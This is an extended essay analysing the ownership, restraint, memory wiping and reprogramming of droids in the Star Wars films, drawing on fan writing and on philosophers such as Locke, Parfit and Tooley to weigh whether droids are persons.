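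Outside the Lars farm, the Jawas line up their captive droids and brush the dust off them while Owen inspects the row. He says he doesn't need a protocol droid. C-3PO quickly mentions his thirty-odd secondary functions and his first job, programming load lifters. Owen checks that he speaks Bocce, tells him to shut up and buys him. The exchange resembles a job interview, but nobody asks C-3PO whether he wants the position, and the Jawas get the money. His eagerness is weak evidence of consent because, as far as he knows, he will be melted down if nobody buys him.

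Owen first picks a red astromech. R2-D2 starts after C-3PO with what the script calls a pathetic beep, and a Jawa stops him with a control box. Then the red droid breaks down, and C-3PO taps Luke on the shoulder to recommend R2-D2 as "a real bargain". The University of Illinois Library's *Script Context*, part of an online exhibit about the screenplay, lists C-3PO's recommendation among the changes in the shooting script of March 1976. In the previous version, Owen and the Jawas settled on R2-D2 without C-3PO's help. The revision gives C-3PO some influence over his friend's fate, but only by having him advertise R2-D2 as merchandise.

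Once the droids are on the farm, everyone discusses R2-D2 as property. C-3PO tells him that Luke is their new master, and R2-D2 answers that he belongs to Obi-Wan Kenobi. At dinner Luke reports this and says the droid may have been stolen. Owen, who has his own reasons for keeping Luke away from Obi-Wan, orders him to have its memory erased and adds, "It belongs to us now." Luke asks what will happen if Obi-Wan comes looking for him. His scruple is real but concerns only the previous owner, as though stealing a droid wronged its owner and not the droid. Although Luke calls R2-D2 "him" where Owen says "it", he does not question whether anyone should own R2-D2 at all.

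R2-D2's claim is apparently false, since Obi-Wan says he doesn't remember ever owning a droid. R2-D2 has claimed one owner to get away from another, presumably because that argument was the most likely to impress Luke.

When Luke catches up with the runaway R2-D2, C-3PO takes the owner's side. He tells R2-D2 that Luke is his "rightful owner" and that he is lucky not to be in a million pieces, and he advises Luke to switch the "little fugitive" off until they get home. Luke declines. He comes off less well in a deleted exchange, in which C-3PO offers to take the blame for the escape. Luke likes the idea and says Owen would probably only deactivate C-3PO for a day or so. C-3PO is appalled and starts to point out that Luke removed R2-D2's bolt. According to the University of Illinois Library's *Longer Search for R2-D2*, the filmmakers cut the exchange for technical reasons, so its absence doesn't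 suggest that anyone thought it made Luke look bad.

### The gift to Jabba

In *Return of the Jedi*, Luke gives R2-D2 and C-3PO to the gangster Jabba the Hutt. He wants to free his friend Han Solo, whom Jabba keeps frozen on a wall as a decoration, and he sends the droids ahead with a recorded message. In the script extract *In Jabba the Hutt's Throne Room*, Luke's recording calls them a gift, and he promises that they are hardworking and will serve Jabba well. C-3PO, who has had no warning, insists that R2-D2 is playing the wrong recording. On the way to the dungeon he wonders what he did, since Luke never complained about his work. EV-9D9, the droid overseer, then tells him that Jabba lost his temper with the last interpreter and disintegrated him.

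Luke's gift of the droids to Jabba is a trick, which is a good defence of his motives. R2-D2 is smuggling in Luke's lightsaber, and Luke soon risks his own life in the same palace. Leia uses an organic friend in a similar way when, disguised as a bounty hunter, she hands Chewbacca over to Jabba and haggles the reward up to thirty-five thousand. Nobody would call her a slave trader for that, so perhaps Luke isn't one either.

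But Chewbacca seems to know the plan. In the cell he tells Han about Luke, and insists when Han doesn't believe him. C-3PO thinks his master has really given him away, and until Luke arrives he works for someone who destroyed his predecessor. The trick works only because Jabba sees nothing odd in a man giving away his droids. Obi-Wan relies on the same custom in the 1977 film when he tells a suspicious stormtrooper that the droids are for sale.

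Luke and Obi-Wan do not mean to part with the droids for good. When they need money for a flight off Tatooine, they sell Luke's landspeeder and keep the droids, though they could hardly have sold R2-D2 while he was carrying the Death Star plans. The heroes still have power over the droids, even if they are reluctant to use some of it.

### Anakin, slave and owner

In *The Phantom Menace*, nine-year-old Anakin and his mother, Shmi, are slaves who share their home with a droid. The gangster Gardulla lost them in a bet to the junk dealer Watto. When Padmé, a young queen travelling in disguise, asks Anakin whether he is a slave, he replies, "I am a person!" Later he shows her C-3PO, the droid he is building to help his mother. When Anakin switches him on, C-3PO introduces himself and asks Padmé how he might serve her.

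Their positions are alike in some respects:

| | C-3PO | Anakin |
|---|---|---|
| How he changes hands | Jawas sell him to Owen; Luke gives him to Jabba | Gardulla bets him on a race and loses him to Watto |
| His work | Translating, chores, farm machinery | Cleaning, repairs, minding Watto's shop |
| What keeps him from leaving | A restraining bolt, under some owners | A transmitter in his body that can blow him up |
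| How the heroes react to his being owned | They take it for granted | Padmé cannot believe that slavery still exists |

Anakin wins his freedom and leaves C-3PO behind, unfinished. Gibbons, Denton and Yu (2025), in *The Life of Droids*, discuss the farewell, in which Anakin promises to make sure that his mother doesn't sell C-3PO "or anything". C-3PO is horrified and repeats, "Sell me?" The promise is kind, but it makes sense only if Shmi could sell him. Anakin is nine, so it's understandable that he doesn't see the resemblance to his own life, but the film's writers must have thought about the sale because they built the joke on it.

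Gibbons and his co-authors compare Anakin to Frankenstein, who also makes a being and abandons it. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anakin is a boy who has to leave, and they half concede this by noting that he, unlike Frankenstein, at least says goodbye. But it does point to a gap in ownership, which gives Anakin the power to finish C-3PO, leave him or pass him on, but no duty that anyone could hold him to.

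### What a restraining bolt does

The fullest description of the bolt comes from Daniel Wallace's guidebook to droids, published in 2006 and so part of Legends. As Gibbons and colleagues quote it, the bolt is an electronic signal disrupter that owners usually attach somewhere prominent on the droid's body. A signal from a handheld "caller" makes the bolt bypass the droid's "motivational programming" and forces the droid to perform particular actions, such as switching itself off.

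When Luke returns to the farm's garage after dinner and finds no droids, he switches on his caller. It hums, and C-3PO pops up from behind a small spaceship with a short yell. GeekDad says that Luke uses the caller to hurt C-3PO, but the script doesn't specify why he yells, and it could equally be from pain or surprise.

A droid wearing a restraining bolt can still talk, scheme and disobey in small ways until someone uses the caller. R2-D2 is wearing his when he lies to Luke about the recording, and C-3PO is wearing his when he hides. The bolt doesn't change what a droid wants, either. R2-D2 is as set on finding Obi-Wan after a night in the sandcrawler as he was before it. The bolt is also removable, and Luke levers it off with a bar in a moment after falling for R2-D2's trick. The University of Illinois Library dates this trick, like C-3PO's sales pitch, to the March 1976 script. In earlier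 drafts, R2-D2 did not talk his way out of the bolt.

In another scene in the script, set in Obi-Wan's house, Luke repairs C-3PO's arm and is about to put the droid's restraining bolt back on. C-3PO looks at him nervously, and Luke thinks about it and leaves the bolt on the table. *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things That Star Wars Slides Right By* mentions this as a deleted scene. It is a pity that it was cut, because it is the only point in the script's Tatooine scenes where Luke considers what the bolt means to the droid wearing it. The same essay says that the two droids don't seem to wear bolts again after the early part of the 1977 film, but it overlooks *Return of the Jedi*, in which EV-9D9 orders a bolt for C-3PO. In the stage directions of *C3PO in the Boiler Room*, both droids are already cringing at the torture behind her.

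Anakin's transmitter does a similar job through fear, so he has to know about it. He has been building a scanner to find it. Removing it is a small operation. *Leaving Tatooine* describes a scene from an early draft in which Watto locates the chip in Anakin's neck and pulls it out with a little blood. The transmitter is clearly crueller because it kills, but the bolt is more intrusive in one way. Anakin could still run and take the consequences, but C-3PO cannot choose to stay hidden once Luke has switched on the caller.

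### Does a restraint presuppose a will?

In *Droids Are Slaves In Star Wars And It Needs To Be Addressed*, Kamal treats the bolt as proof that owners know droids are self-aware. He argues that nobody would need a device to stop a droid from making its own decisions if it couldn't make them.

As it stands, the argument would also apply to machines that decide nothing, such as a parked car with a handbrake or a factory robot with an emergency stop. A player in shaddai's thread made roughly this reply in defence of memory wipes and behavioural inhibitors. The player compared control over droids to a car alarm, called it a safety feature, and asked how people would feel if their appliances wandered off or their laptop refused to run a program because it didn't want to. The same defence could cover restraining bolts.

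The restraining bolt is more like a fence around cattle than a car alarm. A car alarm guards against thieves, but the Jawas fit R2-D2's bolt after they have taken him. When Luke removes it, he says that R2-D2 is probably too small to run away on him, so he is worried about the droid leaving rather than being stolen. Farmers build fences because cattle wander off after things they want, and in that sense a fence presupposes a will. Wallace's "motivational programming" suggests that the bolt does too.

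The restraining bolt shows that droids have aims their owners don't fully control, but this is still a long way from self-awareness. Cattle have such aims too and are not persons, and a robot vacuum cleaner pursues a sort of goal until its owner blocks the doorway. R2-D2's trick on Luke is better evidence for Kamal's conclusion, since a vacuum cleaner can't talk its owner into removing a restraint.

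Whether R2-D2 minds having an owner is less clear. *Feral Ewoks* gives two likely reasons for a droid to run away: it doesn't want the work, or it doesn't want anyone to own it. R2-D2 runs away for a third reason, to deliver Leia's message, which he can't do while working on Owen's condensers. His escape is evidence that Owen is overriding his wishes, which is enough to support the premise, but it isn't a protest against ownership.

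### The cantina

The best-known insult to droids in the films is about exclusion and has little to do with who owns them. When Luke enters a cantina in the port of Mos Eisley with R2-D2 and C-3PO, the bartender says, "We don't serve their kind here!" and tells him the droids will have to wait outside. Several customers glare. Luke asks C-3PO to wait by the speeder to avoid trouble, and C-3PO heartily agrees.

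GeekDad lists the bartender's refusal to serve droids, along with the sale and the bolt, as evidence that droids are slaves, but exclusion is a separate wrong. The bartender would also have turned away a free droid who could pay, and a bar whose customers liked being waited on by slaves might welcome them. In the American South, laws and customs kept black customers out of restaurants and away from lunch counters for most of a century after slavery ended. The bartender's phrase "their kind" recalls those refusals, which is why many viewers see the scene as a picture of segregation. Ownership comes in only through his wording, since he says "your droids" to Luke and never speaks to the droids.

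Alpaugh reads the cantina scene through postcolonial theory, which studies how empires and their heirs treat the people they rule. The essay uses Edward Said's account of marginalization, roughly the condition of not mattering because one is neither central nor powerful, and notes that the cantina admits many species regardless of criminal history. The script supports this point, since moments after the bartender orders Luke's droids out, a customer boasts to Luke that he has the death sentence on twelve systems, and nobody asks him to leave.

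The bartender may have practical reasons for excluding droids. They don't drink, and a bar full of smugglers may not want machines that record conversations. But he gives neither reason. In a 2017 short story that Alpaugh cites, he has a personal vendetta against droids, and the essay connects hostility towards droids generally with the destruction that battle droids caused in the prequels. On that account, the bartender has suffered a real injury, but he holds it against two droids who had no part in it because they are droids, which is a common form of prejudice.

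The extent of the exclusion is uncertain. One GeekDad reader objected that it happens only once in six films. Gibbons and colleagues add a case from *Attack of the Clones*, in which droids refuse to serve other droids, even those running an errand for their human masters. Although these are only two scenes, the cantina regulars and C-3PO behave as if the rule were familiar.

### Where the comparison with American slavery fails

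The scenes on Tatooine recall American slavery in the line-up, the buyer's inspection, the runaway and the talk of a rightful owner. But droids differ from enslaved people in their origins and family ties. Slave traders took Africans from their homes, languages and families, and the law in the American South then made their descendants slaves by birth. Droids come from factories and workshops, so R2-D2 has no lost homeland and no parents or children to be separated from.

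The films have something like the breaking up of families. R2-D2 and C-3PO are nearly separated for good at the sale, and C-3PO begs R2-D2 not to leave him when a guard leads him away in Jabba's palace. They are friends, not kin, but each is the closest thing the other has to family. The full version of this loss happens to organic characters, when Anakin leaves his mother in slavery.

A more important difference is that Luke and Owen could be honestly unsure whether a droid is a person, while slaveholders in America denied the full humanity of people whose humanity was obvious. This makes Luke and Owen less blameworthy.

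Kamal suggests a different model, Japanese feudalism. Lucas based the two droids on the quarrelling peasants in Akira Kurosawa's film *The Hidden Fortress* (1958), so Kamal thinks he carried over its feudal relations by accident. This may explain the droids' deference and bickering. It doesn't explain their sale, because Kurosawa's peasants are poor and cowardly but nobody's property. If anything, the comparison shows that Lucas made the characters property when he turned them into machines.

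The differences between droid servitude and plantation slavery don't answer the inconsistency argument, which requires only that the heroes own persons. Slavery has taken many forms, many of them unlike the plantation. The differences do weaken the case of critics who treat droids as a direct allegory of black Americans, because an allegory encourages the audience to carry over the rest of the comparison too.

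### Made for a purpose

Many defenders of droid ownership accept that droids have minds but deny that this matters. One reader of Alpaugh's essay agrees that droids are sentient but thinks owning them is justified because humans built them to help with particular tasks. On this view, Owen doesn't wrong a droid by setting it to work, just as nobody wrongs a hammer by driving nails with it, even if the droid would rather be elsewhere.

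A maker's purpose explains why someone exists, but it doesn't settle what others may do with him once he has wishes of his own. Farming families have often had children partly to help with the work, but this gave them no right to sell the children. The clone troopers are an even closer case, because a laboratory made them for war as deliberately as any factory made a droid. If manufacture for a purpose gave the customer a right to use the product however he liked, that right would cover the clones too, and few viewers would accept that.

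The owners in the films show little regard for what their droids were built to do. Owen wants C-3PO, an etiquette expert, to work with his moisture vaporators. EV-9D9 sends R2-D2, who repairs starships, to serve drinks on Jabba's barge. Someone who thinks a droid's function justifies its service should object to both assignments.

A GeekDad reader raised a related objection, asking what it means to go against the will of a being designed for certain tasks when it is performing those tasks. That would be a difficult question for a machine that wanted only its work, but it doesn't fit R2-D2, because a droid whose wishes always matched its orders would never need a bolt. The same reader wanted to see a power droid that had decided to become a protocol droid. This is a strict test, and many people who stay in one trade all their lives would fail it, although they are free to refuse a job.

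The comment on Alpaugh's essay adds that droids cannot be oppressed until they can reproduce. Applied to people, this rule would leave infertile people unprotected. The comment also omits the droid factory in *Attack of the Clones*, where C-3PO is shocked to find machines making machines.

Gibbons and colleagues use the purpose of droids to criticize their makers. They take literally C-3PO's complaint, early in the 1977 film, that droids "seem to be made to suffer", because organics design droids for dangerous work that living beings want to avoid. In *The Phantom Menace*, a team of repair droids does the work it was built for by going out onto the hull of a ship under fire. The guns blast all of them except R2-D2 into space, and the ship flies on without them. If the droids felt nothing, only equipment was lost, but if they could feel fear, their builders are responsible for that fear as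 well as for the job.

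## Memory wipes and reprogramming

Owners in the saga can change a droid's mind in two ways. A memory wipe erases what the droid has stored from experience, though it may still want what it wanted before without remembering why. Reprogramming changes its aims or loyalties, so it may no longer care about a past it still remembers. A restraining bolt, by contrast, only stops a droid from acting on its wishes.

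A 2017 Marvel comic about K-2SO, the Imperial security droid who fights for the rebels in *Rogue One*, distinguishes memory wipes from reprogramming unusually clearly. Dexerto's *Andor Season 2 gives K-2SO a shocking introduction that contradicts canon* recounts that the rebel spy Cassian Andor erases part of K-2SO's memory, but the droid still tries to kill him. According to TheWrap's *K-2SO Returns*, Cassian and his allies had to hit a kill switch every time the droid woke up and announced that he wanted to detain or kill Cassian. K-2SO becomes safe to be around only when they manage to reprogram him. The series *Andor* has since replaced this story, but the distinction is still useful.

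Most people in *Star Wars* seem to regard memory wipes as maintenance. In an episode of *The Clone Wars*, the sign outside a droid spa lists "memory flushing" between rust removal and polishing, according to Lucasfilm's *Evil Plans Trivia Gallery*. The sign also lists attaching and removing restraining bolts. In *Solo*, Lando jokes about having L3-37 wiped. The player in shaddai's thread who compared control over droids to a car alarm also thought most people in the galaxy would see a wipe as no different from reformatting a computer after a virus.

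### Two orders, one secret

The heroes' side orders two memory wipes without asking the droid, and neither is for maintenance. In the 1977 film, Owen tells Luke to take R2-D2 to Anchorhead the next day and have his memory erased. Owen wants this done because R2-D2 has mentioned Obi-Wan, who knows the truth about Luke's father. R2-D2 escapes the wipe by slipping away while the family is still at dinner, though as far as the film shows, he never hears about Owen's order.

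*Revenge of the Sith* takes place about nineteen years earlier. Padmé has died after giving birth to Luke and Leia, and Senator Bail Organa, who is adopting Leia, gives C-3PO and R2-D2 to Captain Antilles. According to IMDb, he says, "Treat them well, clean them up, have the protocol droid's mind wiped." C-3PO says, "What?", R2-D2 chuckles, and C-3PO says, "Oh, no!" The last spoken words in a trilogy about a man's fall into evil are thus part of a joke about a frightened servant who is about to lose all his memories. Organa, a kind man, orders the wipe in the same sentence in which he asks Antilles to treat the droids well.

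Bail gives no reason, but presumably his is the same as Owen's. C-3PO knows who the twins' parents are, and he talks too much. Bail, Obi-Wan and Yoda also know the secret, and nobody proposes to erase their memories. R2-D2 keeps his too, perhaps because he is more discreet. An indiscreet human nanny would have endangered the twins just as much as C-3PO, but audiences would hardly have laughed if Bail had ordered her memory erased.

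The writers also had a practical reason for the wipe. *The Phantom Menace* had made Anakin the builder of C-3PO, which raised the question of why the droid never told Luke about his father. Looper's *Star Wars Just Confirmed What We Always Hoped About C-3PO* describes the wipe as an attempt to deal with this. Cracked's *A Single C-3PO Script Change In 'Star Wars* calls it plot convenience, which is fair, but it was convenient only because audiences already accepted that owners could erase a droid.

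Archivum's *Memory Loss* summarizes a later story that gives C-3PO a more dignified part. While he waits for the wipe, a spying protocol droid tries to steal his memory banks. C-3PO accidentally reveals that the twins exist, then pins the spy to the wiping station and starts the machine on both of them. The story turns the film's gag into a sacrifice and gives C-3PO a motive that the film leaves out, although Bail still orders the wipe before C-3PO has any reason to want it.

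### What the first wipe takes from C-3PO

C-3PO has many memories to lose when Bail Organa has him wiped at the end of *Revenge of the Sith*. According to the *Evil Plans Trivia Gallery*, Anakin rebuilt him from an older droid, although *The Phantom Menace* gives the impression that Anakin built him from nothing. In "Evil Plans", an episode of *The Clone Wars*, C-3PO mentions having worked for the chief negotiator of the Manakron system. So Anakin apparently changed much of his body but left him at least some of his memories, whereas Bail has his memories erased and leaves his body alone. C-3PO has also lived with Anakin's mother, attended Anakin's secret wedding to Padmé and been through a war. SlashFilm's *Star Wars Is Still Trying To Explain A Major Rise Of Skywalker* adds that a bounty hunter, Cad Bane, had already wiped him once during that war.

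The 1977 film looks different with this past in mind. When the Jawas sell C-3PO to Owen, the droid is returning to a farm where he used to live, but he introduces himself as a stranger. He thanks "the Maker" for his oil bath without knowing that Luke, standing beside him, is his maker's son. When R2-D2 insists that he belongs to Obi-Wan, C-3PO has no memory of Obi-Wan, so he assumes his friend is malfunctioning and apologizes that he has become a bit eccentric. Nobody intended these ironies in 1977. The 2005 film created them by having C-3PO's memory wiped.

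C-3PO never complains about the missing years. SlashFilm jokes that he is probably used to wipes by now, then adds that he wouldn't know. But a person can suffer a real loss without noticing it, as an heir does when her guardian secretly spends her inheritance.

C-3PO is as polite, anxious and quarrelsome after the memory wipe as before it, and he and R2-D2 still bicker like an old couple.

### The wipe he agrees to

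In *The Rise of Skywalker*, the heroes find a dagger engraved with directions in the language of the Sith, the ancient enemies of the Jedi. C-3PO can read the inscription, but his programming forbids him to translate it. A droidsmith named Babu Frik can bypass the prohibition, but doing so will erase C-3PO's memory. The erasure is necessary because someone had earlier restricted what C-3PO was allowed to say.

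This time C-3PO's friends wait for his consent. Rey, the film's heroine, reminds him that he knows the odds better than any of them. Bam Smack Pow's *Star Wars* (2019) describes him thinking of everything the Resistance, the heroes' side, has already lost, and then going ahead. He turns round for one last look at his friends. Reactor's *The Rise of Skywalker’s Weakest Narrative Choice Nearly Sinks the Story* (2020) finds this wipe more fraught than the earlier ones because "for once, it is his choice". He is under pressure because everyone in the room needs the translation, but like a soldier whose officer asks for volunteers, he can still refuse, and he knows he will lose his memory if he agrees.

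Inverse complains that a stranger wipes C-3PO's memory, "essentially killing him", while nobody in the room seems to care very much. Screen Rant argues that the same scene undermines his willingness to go through with the procedure by revealing that R2-D2 keeps a backup, which makes restoration possible. That is a reasonable criticism of the drama, but it is unfair to C-3PO. His courage depends on what he believes will happen, and he doesn't trust R2-D2's backups.

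The backup works. First, though, C-3PO meets R2-D2 as if for the first time, and R2-D2 beeps in distress. Writers disagree about how much then comes back:

- We Got This Covered says that the backup was several days old, which would leave C-3PO without the journey that led to the wipe, or the wipe itself.
- Michael Kogge's junior novelization goes much further back, to the moment when his maker fitted one of his eyes and he saw a blue-and-white astromech.
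- In a 2023 book by Marc Sumerak, which C-3PO narrates, he is still recovering, and he is glad to have lost his memories of the Clone Wars.

The film doesn't settle the matter. If R2-D2 could restore the moment when C-3PO first saw anything, as in Kogge's version, he may have kept his friend's memories for decades without giving them back, though that may have been prudent while Darth Vader was alive. SlashFilm and Looper both quote Kogge's passage but don't mention this awkward implication.

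### Is a wipe a death?

Locke gave the classic argument for calling it one. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he held that someone is the same person as an earlier one, whatever body he has, if his consciousness reaches back to that earlier person's thoughts and actions, mainly through memory. If a prince's consciousness, with all his memories, entered a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be the prince. Locke also held that someone who irretrievably forgets part of his life is still the same man, meaning the same living human body, but not the same person who did the forgotten things.

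On this account, the droid who leaves Bail's ship in the 2005 film is the same machine as before but a different person. Dork Side of the Force's *Star Wars* (2019) makes a similar claim about the later wipe, that C-3PO sacrifices his memory and "thus his own consciousness". This isn't quite right, because C-3PO is conscious after the wipe and soon talking. Locke would say that somebody else is now conscious in the same body.

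Locke's condition about retrieval makes the backup important. If R2-D2 holds a copy, C-3PO's memories are only temporarily out of reach, and the 2019 wipe resembles a coma more than a death. By Locke's theory, the 2005 wipe killed him, unless Kogge is right about what R2-D2 had stored. It seems odd that C-3PO's death depends on another droid's memory, but this follows from Locke's theory because it bases identity on memory alone.

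Derek Parfit's theory, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is more flexible. He held that a person now and a person later can have direct psychological connections through memories of experiences, intentions that the later person carries out, and beliefs, desires and character traits that persist. The two are strongly connected if they have at least half as many of these connections as normally hold from one day to the next, and psychologically continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. Parfit thought that these relations are what matter in survival, whether or not we call the result the same person. Because direct connections can be more or less numerous, a change can destroy part of what matters.

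A wipe erases C-3PO's memories and any plans or loyalties that depend on them, but leaves his languages, skills and temperament. Parfit gave more weight to connections that are distinctive of the individual. Some of what survives may be standard equipment, since any protocol droid can presumably translate, but his fretfulness is more distinctive. His friendship with R2-D2 was among the most distinctive things about him, and in The Rise of Skywalker (2019) he loses it completely until a backup restores it. After the earlier wipe, in Revenge of the Sith, the two droids stay together and have nineteen years to rebuild it.

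Parfit's account fits the films better than Locke's. A memory wipe gravely injures C-3PO, and the more it removes of what was particular to him, the closer it comes to death. The nearest human case is a woman who loses all memory of her own life after an accident. Her family grieve for what she has lost, but they don't consider her dead. If someone had deliberately caused her amnesia to protect a secret, he would go to prison, and nobody would accept the defence that he was looking after her.

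The survival of C-3PO's manner does little to excuse his owners for wiping his memory. It is the best reason to think that he does not die, but it also means that the same individual has lost memories he used to have. A wipe could be a kindness if the droid himself wanted to forget something terrible, as Sumerak's C-3PO seems to, but not if only his owner wanted it.

Restoring a droid from a backup does not undo the harm of a memory wipe either. If C-3PO's backup really was several days old, he recovers his earlier memories but not the memory of the bravest thing he ever did, and he will have to rely on his friends to tell him about it.

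### Wiping a droid before it becomes a person

Regular wipes suggest another defence of the owners. The Slashdot commenter who compared wiping R2-D2 or C-3PO to wiping a human believed that droids fresh from the factory are not rational beings, but that they develop personalities over time and the more capable ones become sentient. In this account, owners prevent this with regular wipes, sometimes during the nightly recharge, because they want "compliant tools, not resentful slaves". Most droids people meet therefore show little sign of a mind, so most people conclude that droids don't have minds.

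If the commenter is right, an owner who wipes his droids often enough can truthfully say that he has never owned a person, but only because the wipes kept them from becoming people. In shaddai's thread, one player asked whether it is evil to fit droids with inhibitors and wipe their memories if those measures are the only reason selling them is not evil. Another doubted that enslaving beings who would become sentient if left alone was any better than enslaving sentient ones. *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things That Star Wars Slides Right By* compares memory wipes to giving a human a concussion at every sign of an emerging personality.

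The comparison with concussion holds only if the droid is already a person. If it isn't, the owner has a serious argument, which comes from the philosopher Michael Tooley's *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972). Tooley imagined a chemical that would make a kitten grow up with a mind like an adult human's. He argued that nobody is obliged to inject kittens with it, and that if someone injected one by accident, it would not be seriously wrong to stop the process before the kitten developed such a mind. On his view, a potential person has no right to become an actual one. By the same reasoning, an owner who wipes a droid before it becomes a person does no more wrong than someone who never builds it.

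Tooley's argument applies to newborn babies as well as to kittens, since they don't yet have the minds of persons either. He accepted this consequence, but most people would think it monstrous to give a healthy baby a drug that kept her a baby for life, and they would think so for her sake. She can already feel, and things can go well or badly for her, so she loses by never growing up, whereas with contraception there is no child yet to lose anything.

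Wiping a newly wiped droid again, then, wrongs it only if it can already feel. In that case, the owner is keeping a feeling creature permanently undeveloped so that he can go on using it, which wrongs the creature even though no person has yet formed. Otherwise, the wipe wrongs nobody, though the waste of a possible mind may be sad.

C-3PO is the best evidence on whether a droid's personality comes from accumulated experience, and he counts against the owners. *Feral Ewoks* attributes his abundant personality to a lack of wipes, but *Revenge of the Sith*, released eight years before that essay, ends with the order to wipe him. He might have developed a new personality during his later years of service. In *The Rise of Skywalker*, however, he wakes from a complete wipe as courteous and easily alarmed as ever, long before he could have accumulated enough experience to form a new one.

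A defender can reply that C-3PO was very old by then, and that decades of experience had shaped him in ways the wipe didn't erase. This is plausible, since people with severe amnesia usually keep their temperaments. But if so, wipes don't return a droid to its factory state, and an owner can't rely on them to keep it from having a personality. The defence is strongest for a droid that has been wiped regularly since it left the factory, but the films show almost nothing of such droids' inner lives. Even then, an owner who wipes a droid at the first signs of a personality has seen evidence that it can develop one.

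### K-2SO: freed, captured or under new management?

C-3PO loses his memories but keeps his character, while K-2SO's reprogramming does nearly the opposite. In *Rogue One*, K-2SO is a very tall, very blunt droid who works with Cassian. Cassian explains that K-2SO says whatever comes into his circuits, and calls this "a byproduct of the reprogram" (quoted in The Playlist's *‘No One Likes You’*). K-2SO still seems to remember his life before he was reprogrammed. *Andor fans have worked out that K-2SO had a really short lifespan* (Edwards) cites fans who point out that he talks about having been in a parade on Coruscant and seeing the Emperor there.

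The second season of *Andor* shows how K-2SO changed sides. Imperial troops provoke a riot on the planet Ghorman and send in security droids to attack the crowd. One of them hunts Cassian through the square until a local rebel rams it with a vehicle. Cassian takes the wreck back to the rebel base, where technicians repair it. Lucasfilm's *Welcome to the Rebellion* episode guide says the rebels reprogram it, while Kotaku's *K-2SO origins changed* says they only suppress some of its "impulses" and "orders".

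According to Laughing Place's *Mon Mothma Gets Assistance from a New Ally*, when the technicians switch K-2SO on, one offers Cassian protective goggles, but he picks up a weapon instead. The droid's first words are an apology in case he has offended anyone and a request that Cassian point the weapon somewhere else.

Kotaku's distinction matters for the claim that the rebels freed K-2SO. If they only removed the Empire's orders, the sarcastic droid could have been there all along, with no chance to speak. AIPT (2021), which predates *Andor*, credits the reprogramming for his personality and notes that he disobeyed Cassian more than once when he thought an order foolish. A droid who argues with his captain is certainly freer than one who kills on command, but an impulse is part of what someone wants, and technicians who suppress it are choosing his wants for him. In EN World's *Star Wars* thread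 on the season, one contributor argued that people would readily call a biological being a slave if someone had created him to serve and limited his free will with an implant.

Freeing K-2SO would also have meant letting him decide what to do next. The rebels could have removed his readiness to attack them and then asked whether he wanted to join. Instead he goes straight from one army to the other. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, forcing a prisoner of war to serve in the enemy's forces is a grave breach, however just the enemy's cause. Altering a prisoner's mind so that he serves willingly would be hard to defend as an improvement on forcing him.

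The rebels have a good defence for part of what they did. They found a wrecked machine that had just been killing civilians. They could have left it in pieces, but the only safe way to repair it was to alter its orders. Self-defence justifies removing its violence towards them, but not giving it a job.

There is also some doubt about whom the rebels wronged. Delaney, in *K-2SO and the Illusion of Droid Choice in ‘Rogue One’*, asks whether there was ever a "real" K-2SO if others can rewrite his personality and loyalties. The Empire had given him his earlier aims, and he chose neither those nor the later ones. The rebels therefore replaced one owner's purposes with another's, rather than overwriting convictions he had reached himself, and the result was a better life for him and a better cause.

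Locke and Parfit would disagree about whether K-2SO is still the same droid after he is reprogrammed. Locke would say he is, as far back as his memories go. Because Locke tied personal identity to responsibility, K-2SO would also be answerable for anything he remembers doing at Ghorman, which seems harsh given that he was following orders built into him. For Parfit, an abrupt change in K-2SO's central aims would weaken his connection to his earlier self even if he kept every memory. The show doesn't address the question, although Alan Tudyk, who plays K-2SO, thinks there was room to explore the droid's guilt and trauma, according to Dork Side of the Force.

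Tudyk also imagines a period of learning after the reprogramming, in which K-2SO and Cassian slowly came to trust each other. Fabello (2025) reports in *Andor's Alan Tudyk Captures the Childlike Joy of K-2SO* that Tudyk thinks of Cassian as a kind of father to the droid. This is an actor's private theory about a year that happens mostly off screen, but it suggests how K-2SO's loyalty could become his own. Children don't choose their first values either, but they make them their own by testing them, as K-2SO does whenever he refuses an order.

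K-2SO's death in *Rogue One* is the strongest evidence that he succeeds. He holds off stormtroopers so that Cassian and Jyn Erso, the film's heroine, can steal the Death Star plans. Before he dies, he locks the vault door behind them and tells them how they might still get the plans out. Delaney concludes that he died a hero because he chose to, and a compatibilist about free will, such as Salerno, could agree despite the reprogramming.

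K-2SO's choice at the vault came at the end of his service, so it can't supply the consent that was missing when technicians reprogrammed him. The reprogramming gave him a new owner. The rebellion allowed him much more freedom than the Empire had, and he used it to become Cassian's friend, but neither *Andor* nor *Rogue One* shows anyone telling him that he may leave.

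## L3-37's campaign and her end in Solo

L3-37 is the first droid in the *Star Wars* films to object to droid servitude itself, and she says loudly and often that droids ought to be free. R2-D2 runs away to deliver a message and K-2SO argues with his orders, but neither makes that claim.

*Solo* takes place roughly ten years before the 1977 film. The young Han Solo has helped lose a shipment that a crime syndicate wanted. To make up for it, he and his crew plan to steal coaxium, an unstable starship fuel, from the mines of Kessel. They need a fast ship, so they go to Lando Calrissian, a gambler who won the *Millennium Falcon* at cards. L3-37 is Lando's co-pilot.

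### Where the character came from

An art book that came with the film's Blu-ray credits George Lucas with the idea of droid rights, which he supposedly devised in the early 2000s. Wookieepedia points out that this seems inconsistent with Lucas's statements from about that time. In a 2004 featurette and a 2005 interview, he said that droids were programmed to act like human beings and had no soul. Both accounts could be true, since a writer can invent a campaign that he thinks is mistaken. But if droids feel nothing, a campaign for their rights would satirize the campaigners.

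Jon Kasdan, who wrote *Solo* with his father Lawrence, told a different story in notes that GameSpot collected. He said he and his father conceived L3-37 in conversations with Phil Lord and Chris Miller, the film's original directors, whom Ron Howard later replaced. The character came from a remark by Miller, who found it funny that the bartender in the 1977 film objected to C-3PO, since droids seem to be the least rowdy people in the galaxy. The finished film keeps a trace of this when L3-37 leaves a lodge on the planet Vandor and complains, "They don't even serve our kind here" (as transcribed in MovieQuotesandMore's *Solo*).

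Both accounts could be true, because the art book is about the idea of droid rights and Kasdan is talking about the character. If Kasdan is right, she began as a joke about where droids may drink, which is about exclusion rather than ownership. That may be why the film is vague about whether anyone owns her.

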